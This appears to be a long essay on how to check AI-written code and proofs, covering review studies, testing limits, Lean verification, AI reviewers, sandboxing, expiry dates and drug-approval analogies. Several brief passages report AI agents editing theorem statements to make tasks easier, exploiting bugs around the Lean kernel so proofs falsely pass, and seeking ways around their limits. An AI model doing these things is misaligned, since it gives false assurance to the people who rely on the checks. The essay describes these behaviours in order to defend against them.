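Few companies now hold inspections like Fagan's. In modern code review, the author posts a change online and one or more colleagues comment on it when they have time. This is quicker and cheaper than an inspection, and people use it for more than finding faults.

Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius (2009) classified the defects that reviewers found in nine industrial reviews and a set of student reviews. About a quarter were functional, meaning that the program would do the wrong thing. The other three-quarters made the code harder to understand or change later, for example through a confusing name or a duplicated section. Fixing these makes a script easier to repair in five years, but it doesn't change the wages the script calculates this week.

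Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They observed, interviewed and surveyed developers, and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was still the main reason people gave for reviewing, but the reviews had less to do with defects than people expected, and more to do with spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and suggesting other solutions.

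If a payroll script gets twenty review comments, fifteen may be about names and layout and none about overtime pay. The review may still have been worth doing, but the number of comments doesn't show a manager how safe the script is to run.

### Size, time and familiarity

Fagan suggests that people reading systems software carefully prepare at about 125 lines an hour and inspect the code at about 150. Inspectors of Aetna's business program worked much faster, preparing at about 709 statements an hour and inspecting at about 539. Most teams became less effective after two hours, so he recommends limiting meetings to two hours and holding at most two a day.

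Limiting an agent to twenty minutes does very little to limit the work of checking what it wrote. In that time it might write 120,000 characters, or 3,000 lines of 40 characters each. At Aetna's rates, each inspector would need about four hours to prepare and five and a half hours in meetings, which comes to nearly 40 hours for a team of four. At the rates for systems software, the team would need about 176 hours, and the meetings alone would take a working week.

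In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected programmers' blog and Reddit posts about AI and code review. Many programmers said they skimmed because there was too much to read, and several thought that clean, professional-looking code made them less careful. These are opinions, often from early adopters or companies with something to sell, but they fit the experimental evidence. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions to code, and more complex code made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions. Labeling a revision as written by a person or an AI had no reliable effect.

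Knowing a particular program is different from having general experience. Edmundson's results suggest that years of experience in the field don't guarantee a better security review, while Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers' understanding of the code affected the quality of their comments. For the payroll script, the most useful reviewer might be a junior programmer who used to work nights at the company.

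### An independent check that left out the joint

Structural engineers have relied on independent checks for much longer than programmers have. In the 1980s, Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers modelled design checking and distinguished between the designer's own checking, a detailed check by someone else, and a quick overview by an experienced engineer. An overview can catch a beam that is obviously too small, but someone may have to repeat the calculations for a joint to find a mistake in them.

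On March 15, 2018, an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road and killed six people. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the failure to a joint near one end of the main span. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the force on the joint and overestimated its strength.

The design had passed an independent peer review, which Florida required for this type of bridge. FIGG had hired another firm, Louis Berger, to do it. Louis Berger analysed the bridge as it would stand when complete, but did not analyse the stages of construction or check the joints in detail. The bridge fell during construction. The reviewing engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and schedule agreed with FIGG did not allow for it.

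The NTSB called the review inadequate and listed it among the factors that contributed to the collapse. It also found that Louis Berger lacked the state qualification for this kind of work. Cracks had appeared at the joint before the bridge fell, and the NTSB criticized FIGG for not recognizing how serious they were and not getting an independent review of its plan to deal with them.

One case can't show how often peer reviews fail, but it does show why "an independent engineer checked the design" is too vague to rely on. A reviewer can do the agreed work competently without checking the part that later fails, and people who know only that a review took place have less reason to check for themselves. In the payroll example, the company might ask a programmer to check the script's connection to the bank, and the manager might later remember only that a programmer had checked the script.

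### How people review changes written by AI

Public code projects now provide a lot of data on whether people look at AI-written changes at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, only other AI systems had reviewed 22.7%, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

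Those figures seem alarming until one compares them with changes written by people. In projects that received both kinds, the results were:

| Review on record | Changes by AI agents | Changes by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People reviewed or discussed about 30% of AI-written and human-written changes alike, counting changes that got no review in the total. So in these projects, much of the lack of human review had little to do with whether an AI wrote the change. The projects' maintainers and how much time they have may matter more.

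On agents' changes, however, 25.9% of human comments were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6% on changes by people. Ordinary review comments made up 65.5%, compared with 93.6%. This category includes both detailed criticism and remarks like "looks good to me", because Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate the two. Other researchers have found comments on agents' changes that dealt with documentation, code structure, style, testing and security.

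The share of agents' changes that gets no human review may also have fallen quickly. Among changes that projects had accepted, Agarwal and colleagues found that this share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for people's changes. But much of the review was not independent. The developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' changes, while the comparable figure for people's changes was 21.5%. Whether agents' changes got independent review more often or less often than people's depended on whether that developer was counted as a reviewer or as an author.

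Agarwal and colleagues contrast their trend with research by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more of the agents' changes over time and commented less. Both could be right, because more projects may now require somebody to approve an agent's work while the people who do so become less careful with practice. Reviewers may also have learned which changes are safe to approve quickly, and a count of approvals can't distinguish this from carelessness.

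### The evidence reviewers want

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries on what they say would convince them as reviewers, with matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes.

| Answer | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
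| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they have reasoned through all critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would approve with a note if one part remained uncertain | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would block approval until the uncertainty was resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents relied less on tests as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes, but more of them said they would run or inspect the tests (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human-written changes). This makes sense if the same agent wrote the code and its tests, because an agent that doesn't know about the night shift will probably leave it out of both, and every test will still pass. Twice as many respondents said they would rewrite some of the difficult logic themselves as for human-written changes, but this was still only 20.5%.

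Of the 158 people who described AI-written changes as harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its field, and 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but wasn't. Almost 30% mentioned having no one who could explain the change and answer for it. For example, someone who asked an agent for a payroll script may never have considered why it treats midnight as the end of a shift, which a person who wrote the script by hand could usually explain.

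These answers describe sensible standards, but Rahman, Alam and colleagues did not watch anyone review code, and the respondents may behave quite differently at the end of a long day. Braz and Bacchelli's survey gives reason to suspect this. So does the experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which developers told that an AI had written a revision were not reliably more cautious about accepting it. However, that experiment involved single revisions, where project knowledge and responsibility matter less than they do for a whole change.

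### What a repository cannot record

None of the figures from GitHub measures how many faults reviewers miss. If a change contains N faults and a reviewer finds a fraction d of them, the number of faults in the comments is at most

N × d

A reviewer who reports five faults may have found all of them, or only five of fifty. A review with no comments is just as ambiguous, because a maintainer may read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and accept it without comment. Duma and colleagues make this point about silent approvals, and they did not assess the quality of the code or the reviews.

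Following the code for longer helps, since some missed faults appear later as bug reports or repairs. But the number of reports also depends on how many people use the program and how closely they look, so a program with few users can be full of faults and have no reports. Agents and people also tend to get different kinds of tasks, so a difference in later repairs may reflect the task rather than the review.

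A better test would borrow Basili and Selby's design. Researchers could collect changes by agents and by people that contain known faults, match them for size and difficulty, and give them to reviewers who know the project. Only some reviewers would be told who wrote each change. The researchers would also need to include changes with no known faults, since a reviewer could avoid approving any faulty change by rejecting everything. Such an experiment would take many hours of skilled people's time, which is probably why studies count comments much more often.

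### What people contribute besides finding faults

A reviewer can prevent harm without finding a fault, by rejecting a script that nobody asked for or that does the same job as software the company already has. Deciding whether the work is wanted can be much easier than deciding whether it is correct. The respondents who said they would block an uncertain change were also using this power to reject work without identifying what is wrong with it.

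Review can also make authors more careful. Fagan found that programmers who received a detailed list of their errors usually improved on later parts of the same project. Agarwal and colleagues collected writing by programmers, some of whom argued for banning "the AI did it" as an excuse, so that whoever submits a change has to answer for it. The person who started an agent may check its script more carefully before showing it to a colleague, even if the agent has already stopped and the prospect of review can't affect it. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly experience and opinion.

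The longest-lasting benefit of code review may be shared understanding. Drawing on programmers' writing, Agarwal and colleagues propose that careful review gives a team a working knowledge of its own code and a sense that somebody is responsible for it. Skimming provides neither, so the next review is harder and reviewers are more likely to skim again. AI reviewers could take over some of the reading, but several programmers worried that the team would then understand even less. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory to test, and a team might learn just as much from writing good documentation or fixing faults together.

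Understanding the script could have helped the payroll company even if the review had missed the overtime fault. A clerk who had gone through the script with a programmer would have known that it existed and roughly how it counted hours. When a night worker complained in the second month that her pay was $3 short, the clerk might have known where to look.

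## What tests, proofs and AI reviewers add to human checking

Human reviewers misread code, get tired and overlook unusual cases. A company that doesn't want to rely on one programmer's reading of its payroll script can also run the script on test cases, ask for a mathematical proof that it follows the pay rules, or have another AI system review it.

### How much testing can show

Running a program reveals what it does, even if everyone who read the code misunderstood it. A computer can also repeat thousands of tests after every change. But tests cover only the cases that somebody tries, and passing them is weak evidence against rare failures.

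Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined this limit for programs whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. In their model, a program receives K inputs an hour and has the same small probability p of failing on each. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

(1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ e^(−λt)

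where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that λ is below one per billion hours. If the true rate were exactly one per billion hours, the program would still have a chance of e^(−t/10⁹) of getting through the test. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the manufacturer must test for long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

t = −ln(0.05) × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

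Running one copy for three billion hours without a failure would take about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli's own target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that only just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that remain rarely show. In an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. They extended the trend and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet their target. Finding the last of those faults would take more than 300,000 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the reliability researcher Littlewood similarly concludes that the reliability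 anyone can scientifically claim for software is "relatively modest".

The payroll script is much easier to test, because the amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs, not the number of hours. An aircraft's controls may receive ten inputs a second, while the script gets one batch of time sheets a night. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day could meet their target after 1.32 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They consider this optimistic, partly because someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

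The same formula is useful for less demanding targets. If all n cases drawn at random from real use come out correct, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 3,000 correctly paid shifts would be good evidence that the script gets fewer than one shift in 1,000 wrong.

The rule works only if the test cases resemble the real ones. The overtime fault affected every night shift, so working out one real night-shift payslip by hand would have exposed it, even though a million more time sheets like the agent's old ones would not have.

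### Accepting a proof without reading it

A proof can cover every case at once, including all 4 × 10^31 ways to start and end a week of five shifts. But long proofs are hard for people to check, and an AI system can write proofs far longer than anyone wants to read.

Lean, a language for writing mathematics and programs, separates writing a proof from checking it. Its proofs spell out every step in enough detail for a small program, called the kernel, to check that each step follows from the rules of logic and reject the proof if one doesn't. People therefore need to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof.

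This makes even error-prone models useful for writing proofs. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes using AI agents to translate research mathematics into Lean. Translating one 145-page paper took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines. The mathematician Armstrong gives much of the writing to a cheap model that gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models fix the rest. A mistake in a proof step only takes time to fix, whereas the same error rate would be alarming in a payroll script that went straight into use.

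In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a claim about how waves focus that the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Yang Liang (2026) explained in *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that a wave may focus extremely sharply, but only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. The models produced it on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. OpenAI announced the result on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and described the manuscripts it was releasing as "a form of raw research data".

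A mathematician can accept from the Lean version that the theorem is true without following the argument, but still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, such as what counts as a wave and how to measure its focusing. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns that Lean's kernel "only checks proofs, not statements". If someone had accidentally defined "wave" so that only a completely flat one qualified, the theorem would be trivial, and the kernel would still accept it.

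This still saves a lot of reading. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, the papers ran to 249 pages, but each came with a Lean proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), people still had to read the formal statement and decide whether it expressed the question that mattered.

People also want to understand a proof, and they don't always do so by reading it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November on mathematicians who were simplifying one of OpenAI's proofs in number theory. One of them, Bryce Kerr, generally asks an AI to explain the main ideas of AI papers and then tries to fill in the details, instead of reading the papers directly.

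### What the formal statement can leave out

A Lean proof may cover less than the paper that accompanies it. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) pointed out that the Lean proof establishes that one such space exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers also state that infinitely many exist. A reader told only that Lean had checked the work might think it had checked this broader result too.

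The formal version can also assume too much. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) was translated into Lean by the model GPT-5.6-Sol at its author's request. Nine days later, it emerged that two branches of the main theorem's Lean proof relied on extra assumptions that nobody had derived from the paper's own. The Lean proof was valid, but it proved something weaker than the paper's theorem.

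An agent that can't prove a theorem might also make the task easier by changing the statement. Armstrong prevents this by "freezing" the most important statements so the agents can't edit them. A person can then check those statements once instead of after every change.

Bugs in the checker itself are a smaller concern. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that kernel bugs that let false statements pass are rare, though not unknown. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) says that AI models can also exploit bugs in the software around the kernel, making a proof appear to pass when the kernel never properly checked it. One defence is a tool called Comparator. According to its page on Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, it confirms that a solution uses only permitted assumptions and that the kernel accepts it, and it can also run a second, separately written kernel.

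### Proved programs with the wrong specification

Proving a program correct means proving that it meets its specification. Suppose the payroll specification defines overtime as time worked beyond eight hours in one calendar day. A shift that starts in the evening would then rarely earn overtime, because the minutes after midnight count towards the next day. The faulty script would meet this specification on every possible time sheet, and a proof of that would be correct, but the script would still underpay the night workers.

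Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an even simpler example. A program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires the answer to be zero or more. A program can therefore always return 0 and still meet the specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

Vempaty and colleagues also examined how much "verified" means in practice by using Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method of generating code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. On a set of simple Python tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no condition on what the result should be, and only 1.9% contained one that referred to a definition in the specification. For most of the programs, Dafny had confirmed basic properties, such as that the program would finish, but had not proved that it did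 the requested job. The researchers stress that the method they reproduced never asked for such conditions, and that a condition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition.

Their own system does require the reference. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 14.82% failed on a harder set. These failures show that a company should keep testing programs that come with proofs, although a failed test doesn't prove that the specification was at fault.

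AI systems have become much better at writing proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a collection of more than 12,000 problems in which a system receives a specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. When the collection was released, the success rate in Lean was only 27%.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested more recent agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on a different benchmark, CLEVER. Each of its 161 small problems has an English description and a specification that a person wrote in Lean. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed the whole task for one problem. Where the human-written specification was sound, the best of these agents wrote a program and proved it correct 92.3% of the time.

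But the human-written specification was often not sound. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in the specifications for 80 of the 161 problems, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Another 13 problems had ambiguous descriptions. So for small problems, writing the right specification now seems harder than proving that a program meets it, at least for people.

The agents may be better at writing specifications too. Up to 98.8% of the specifications they wrote were judged valid, though largely by the agents themselves, with some inspection by the researchers. A company could ask an agent to write its payroll specification, but someone would still have to check it against the employment contracts.

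### AI reviewers in real projects

An AI reviewer can work without a specification. It can read all of the code in minutes, where a team of human inspectors would need days, and it can do so again after every change. It therefore helps most where fatigue and lack of time limit human checking. It is harder to establish how many faults it finds.

Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, and two colleagues studied reviews of AI-written changes on GitHub. Among changes that had received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer, they compared those that only people had reviewed with those that only AI agents had reviewed:

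| Reviewers | Changes | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| AI agents only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |

Chowdhury and Ferdous also read the agents' comments on the 98 changes that projects had closed. On 59 of those changes, fewer than about a third of the comments raised a substantial problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or poor design. They conclude that noisy comments contribute to changes being abandoned, and that AI agents should support human reviewers instead of replacing them.

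The recommendation is sensible, but the merge rates are weak support for it. Maintainers may ignore a change they don't want, leaving an AI agent as its only reviewer, and nobody will merge it however good the comments are. A reviewer that found more real faults would also lower the merge rate. The researchers identified substantial comments partly by searching for keywords, and more than a third of the 98 changes had comments from GitHub's security scanner, which has a narrower job than a general reviewer. They acknowledge that their results show correlation, not causation.

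Other cited research found that developers acted on about 60% of comments from human reviewers, but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI agents, depending on the agent. If developers learn to ignore an AI reviewer, they may also ignore it when it finds the overtime fault.

In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos models discovered security vulnerabilities that had been in existing software for decades. These discoveries are strong evidence that ordinary review and testing leave serious faults behind, and they show that a capable AI reviewer can find faults in code that people have already examined. They don't provide a detection rate, though, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the models missed in the same programs.

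A reviewer's value also depends on how much of the work it reviews is bad. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in a comparison Anthropic published in November. Maintainers can refuse a change because it is clumsy or hard to maintain, so a change that fails the benchmark isn't necessarily faulty.

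Still, a score near 50% leaves many bad changes for a reviewer to catch. Suppose 49 of every 100 changes should be accepted, and a reviewer approves all of those and 10% of the other 51. About 54 changes get through, and a maintainer would have refused five of them, or 9%.

### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistake

A second reviewer, human or AI, helps only to the extent that it catches problems the first one missed. Copies of the model that wrote the code may well miss the same problems.

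Suppose an agent's code contains 100 faults. Ninety are slips, such as a mistyped variable, and each review by the same model catches 90% of the slips that remain. The other ten come from misunderstandings that the model shares with its copies, and each review catches only 10% of those. The first review leaves 18 faults, nine of each kind. The second leaves nine and the third more than seven, nearly all of them misunderstandings. If each review missed 18% of faults independently of the others, the second would leave about three faults and the third fewer than one.

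Engineers encountered this problem long before they used AI. They hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, in a 1986 experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the average version failed on 0.07% of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. The actual number was much greater, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some researchers disputed the experiment, but others obtained similar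 results.

Testing can easily miss mistakes that different versions of a program share. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so joint failures would be extremely rare if the versions failed independently. If the true rate of joint failures were one in ten million hours, about 1,000 times higher than independence predicts, the engineers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

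Different human programmers wrote Knight and Leveson's versions. Two copies of an AI model have the same training and weights, so their mistakes probably overlap more than the programmers' did. Chowdhury and Ferdous note that AI agents often review code written by models from the same provider.

The evidence on AI authors and reviewers comes mostly from individual projects, which can't establish a rate. In *An equidistribution conjecture*, several independent AI reviews approved arguments that had gaps. The gaps emerged only when GPT-5.6-Sol tried to write the arguments in Lean, and the model then repaired them. The author concluded that informal agreement among AI systems "is not a certificate of correctness".

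*AI4SLT* (2026), a project to write statistical learning theory in Lean, reports that three wrong formal statements survived several rounds of the AI checking its own work. In one, the agent had treated a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, even though the curve could rise and fall. The agent kept reporting that its proof was unfinished and proposing ever larger changes to the argument. Eventually a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements themselves were wrong. *AI4SLT* recommends checking every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and rechecking the statement if its proof stays unfinished.

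In the first project, the Lean kernel caught what the AI reviewers had missed because it doesn't accept a step just because it sounds plausible. In the second, a person tried particular cases. A company with limited time should therefore prefer a different kind of check to another review by the same model. If the payroll agent assumed that a shift ends at midnight, three more copies of it may make the same assumption. The payroll clerk could check this in ten minutes by calculating one night worker's pay by hand and comparing it with the script's answer.

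## Putting limits on the artifact instead of the process

No set of checks finds every fault, so the company can also limit what the script can do once it is in use. Any fault the checks miss then does less harm.

Suppose the operating system stops the script after five minutes each night. The script can access only one payroll database, so it no longer contacts the bank, and a separate payment program sends the amounts it calculates. The script expires after a year unless someone renews it.

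The time limit would stop an endless loop without the company needing to know in advance whether the script halts. The access limit would keep a back door from reaching the rest of the network. Neither would help the night workers, because the script runs for only a few seconds and does its damage inside the database it has to access.

Renewal could help them, if whoever renews the script first checks a night-shift payslip. Over five years, the fault costs the night shift about $220,000. If each yearly check has a chance c of finding it, independently of earlier checks, the fault lasts for an average of

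1/c

years. With c = 0.5 that is two years, or about $88,000. With c = 0.1 it is ten years, so the renewal date achieves very little. Independence is also optimistic, since a clerk who uses the same checklist every year may miss the fault every time.

Several other limits are available, and they restrict different things:

| Limit | How it works | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Execution limit | The operating system stops the program after a set time or amount of memory | The length and cost of each run |
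| Narrow permissions | The system refuses access to anything not on a list | What the artifact can reach directly |
| Expiry date | The artifact stops working unless someone renews it | How long it runs without anyone deciding that it should |
| Staged release | A few people use it before everyone does | How many people an early fault affects |
| Monitoring | Someone compares its results with what they should be | How long a fault goes unnoticed |
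| Rollback | The owner restores an earlier version or earlier records | How long damage to the owner's own systems lasts |
| Recall | The maker traces the copies and withdraws them | How many copies stay in use |

### Stopping and confining a program

Sandboxing means running a program in a restricted environment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of Linux, which can give a program its own separate set of files, network connections and other running programs. Similarly, an agent system called IronClaw lets its tools open files only in their workspace and contact only web addresses on a list, but this protection doesn't cover tools that IronClaw calls through a separate server. Sandboxing works only if every effect that matters has to pass through the sandbox.

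The payroll script's most important effect passes through the payment program, which sends whatever amounts are in the database. The company could put a limit on that program too, such as a maximum daily total. This would stop the script from paying everyone 60 times their wages, but not from paying the night shift $3 too little.

A time limit can also cause harm. If the operating system stops the script after it has recorded 12 of 40 payments, the other 28 people go unpaid, unless the programmer has made the script save either all the payments or none.

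### Noticing a fault and undoing it

If a fault does h dollars of harm a day, and the company takes d days to notice it and r days to repair it, the total harm is

h × (d + r)

Staged release reduces h, monitoring reduces d and rollback reduces r. At $120 a day, a fault that the company notices after 30 days and repairs in two costs the workers $3,840. If a staged release has put only four of the 40 night workers on the new script, the same fault costs them $384.

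The choice of people for the first stage matters as much as their number. If the company tries the script on the day staff first, nobody loses any money, so nobody learns about the fault. The length of the stage matters too, because a trial in October and November would not reveal that the tax rates will be wrong in January.

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on AI agents with lasting state and found some form of rollback in only 27. They point out that this count combines three different tasks. At the payroll company, these would be restoring the agent's notes, sorting out a payment run that stopped halfway, and recovering money that has already left the bank. The last is the hardest, because changing the company's own records can't bring the money back.

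Stopping a fault can also leave its cause in place. Chen and colleagues note that one successful attack proves that an agent is vulnerable, but proving that it has recovered requires checking every place where the bad information could take effect again. For example, a manager who blocks one wrong payment has not shown that next week's payments will be right.

Copies make recall difficult too. The company can withdraw the script from its three subsidiaries in an afternoon if it kept a list of who received it, but without one it can only ask around.

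### What happened to approved drugs

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether a careful check before use is enough. In the United States, a new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which relies largely on clinical trials.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event after approval. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals.

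So approval regularly missed risks that the FDA later considered worth acting on. The FDA rarely had to take a drug off the market, and most of these drugs stayed in use with better information about their dangers. A later warning doesn't prove that the approval was a mistake, since the drug may still do more good than harm.

Part of the explanation is that most of the trials behind FDA approvals, according to the medical news site MDedge, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 patients, but it would harm about 100 of the first million people to take the drug. A side effect that takes two years to develop would not appear in a six-month trial.

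When drugs are checked less before approval, more safety problems seem to turn up afterwards. In Downing and colleagues' data, drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on earlier evidence, had about twice the rate of later safety events. Drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline had nearly twice the rate of the others. Rushed reviewers may have missed more, but difficult applications may also be more likely to take until the deadline. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, after a median of 2.2 years. That count includes ordinary new warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out, so the two studies' overall rates are not comparable.

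It is less clear how much stronger monitoring helps. A 2007 law expanded the FDA's powers to monitor drugs after approval and to require further studies. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared 560 drugs approved before and after the law took effect, and found no statistically significant difference in the time to the first safety action. But the estimate was very uncertain, and was consistent with anything from a large speed-up to a slight delay. Among drugs that had a safety action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

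The payroll company can compare any payslip with the right answer, whereas a doctor often can't tell whether a drug caused a particular heart attack. But drug regulators employ people to look for harm after approval, and the company had nobody doing this.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a general problem with controlling technology. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

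When the agent wrote the payroll script, correcting the overtime rule would have taken a minute, but nobody knew it was wrong. By the time a night worker could prove the error five years later, the company had a budgeting tool and several contracts that relied on the script's figures.

Collingridge responded to the difficulty of controlling technology by recommending technologies that people can correct cheaply after a mistake. He preferred low fixed costs, many small units over a few very large ones, and designs that let people find and fix an error before it becomes expensive. This approach gives up some economies of scale. The payroll company might apply it by keeping the overtime rules in a table that a clerk can edit and letting each subsidiary run its own script.

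AI agents make part of this easier, because an agent may be able to rewrite the script in twenty minutes. But it can't renegotiate the contracts, so the hard part of changing course becomes changing whatever people have built around the code.

The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma suggests. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a known pollutant, so regulators can prepare for the harm before they understand the technology. Underpayment is also a familiar harm. The company couldn't have known which line of the script would be wrong, but it could have known that payroll software sometimes underpays people, and checked for that. Parson also counts aviation and nuclear power as successes. Their risks are harder to calculate, but a limited number of competent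 organisations run the systems and build in several layers of protection.

He is more pessimistic about capabilities that spread widely. His example is gene-editing kits, which were then starting to sell for about $200. He thinks that once thousands of hobbyists have them, the only broad options are to have intervened earlier or to hope for the best.

Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for not explaining how to identify the people affected by a technology, or how they would get the influence over it that he wanted them to have. This criticism applies to the payroll company, where a yearly renewal would probably work better if it needed the agreement of someone from the night shift as well as a manager.

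### Artifacts that nobody can call back

How well these limits work depends heavily on who controls the artifact. A company can stop a script or an agent on its own server at any time, but not a copy that a stranger has downloaded. Similarly, the author of the Slammer worm could not have stopped it on the 75,000 machines it infected.

Owners can withdraw a physical design from use, but closing a bridge means long detours, and replacing it takes years. A less disruptive limit may still help, even if nobody has found the fault. A strict cap on the amount of construction material on the I-35W bridge might have prevented the collapse that day, although its plates would still have been too thin.

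A publisher can take down a text but can't remove it from other people's files or memories. Discoveries are even harder to withdraw, because other people can make them again. Anthropic and OpenAI could restrict access to their cryptographic findings in December 2026 because they had not published the methods. For text and discoveries, nearly all the useful limits apply before release, so the review matters much more.

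### Why people avoid or remove limits

Limits cost money because renewals take staff time. If a company has 1,000 scripts and renews each one once a year, at four hours per renewal, the work takes 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. The company can avoid most of this work by giving short renewal periods only to scripts that handle wages, personal data or something else important, but someone then has to decide which scripts those are. A small formatting script can become important later, when other programs start to use its output.

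A more serious objection to expiry dates is that people come to depend on the artifact. If the payroll script expires on a Thursday and nobody has checked it, the company must choose between renewing it unchecked and not paying anyone on Friday. It will renew the script, and after a few years the renewal will be a formality. The company can enforce the expiry date only if it has another way to pay people, such as an older program that still works, and keeping one ready adds to the cost.

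People also remove limits that get in their way. An employee whose script fails with an "access denied" message may give it full access and forget to revoke it. Anyone with a copy of the code can delete an expiration date written into it. Limits last longer when someone else enforces them, so a cap on the company's daily payments is safer if the bank applies it than if the script does. Permissions also need to be checked when they are used. Ding and colleagues propose that an agent's authority may shrink over time but should never silently grow back, so that an expired permission can't authorize a new action.

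If the artifact is an agent, it may also look for ways around its limits, which an ordinary script can't do. That is a reason to enforce its limits from outside the agent and keep its permissions especially narrow.

### What companies do with AI agents

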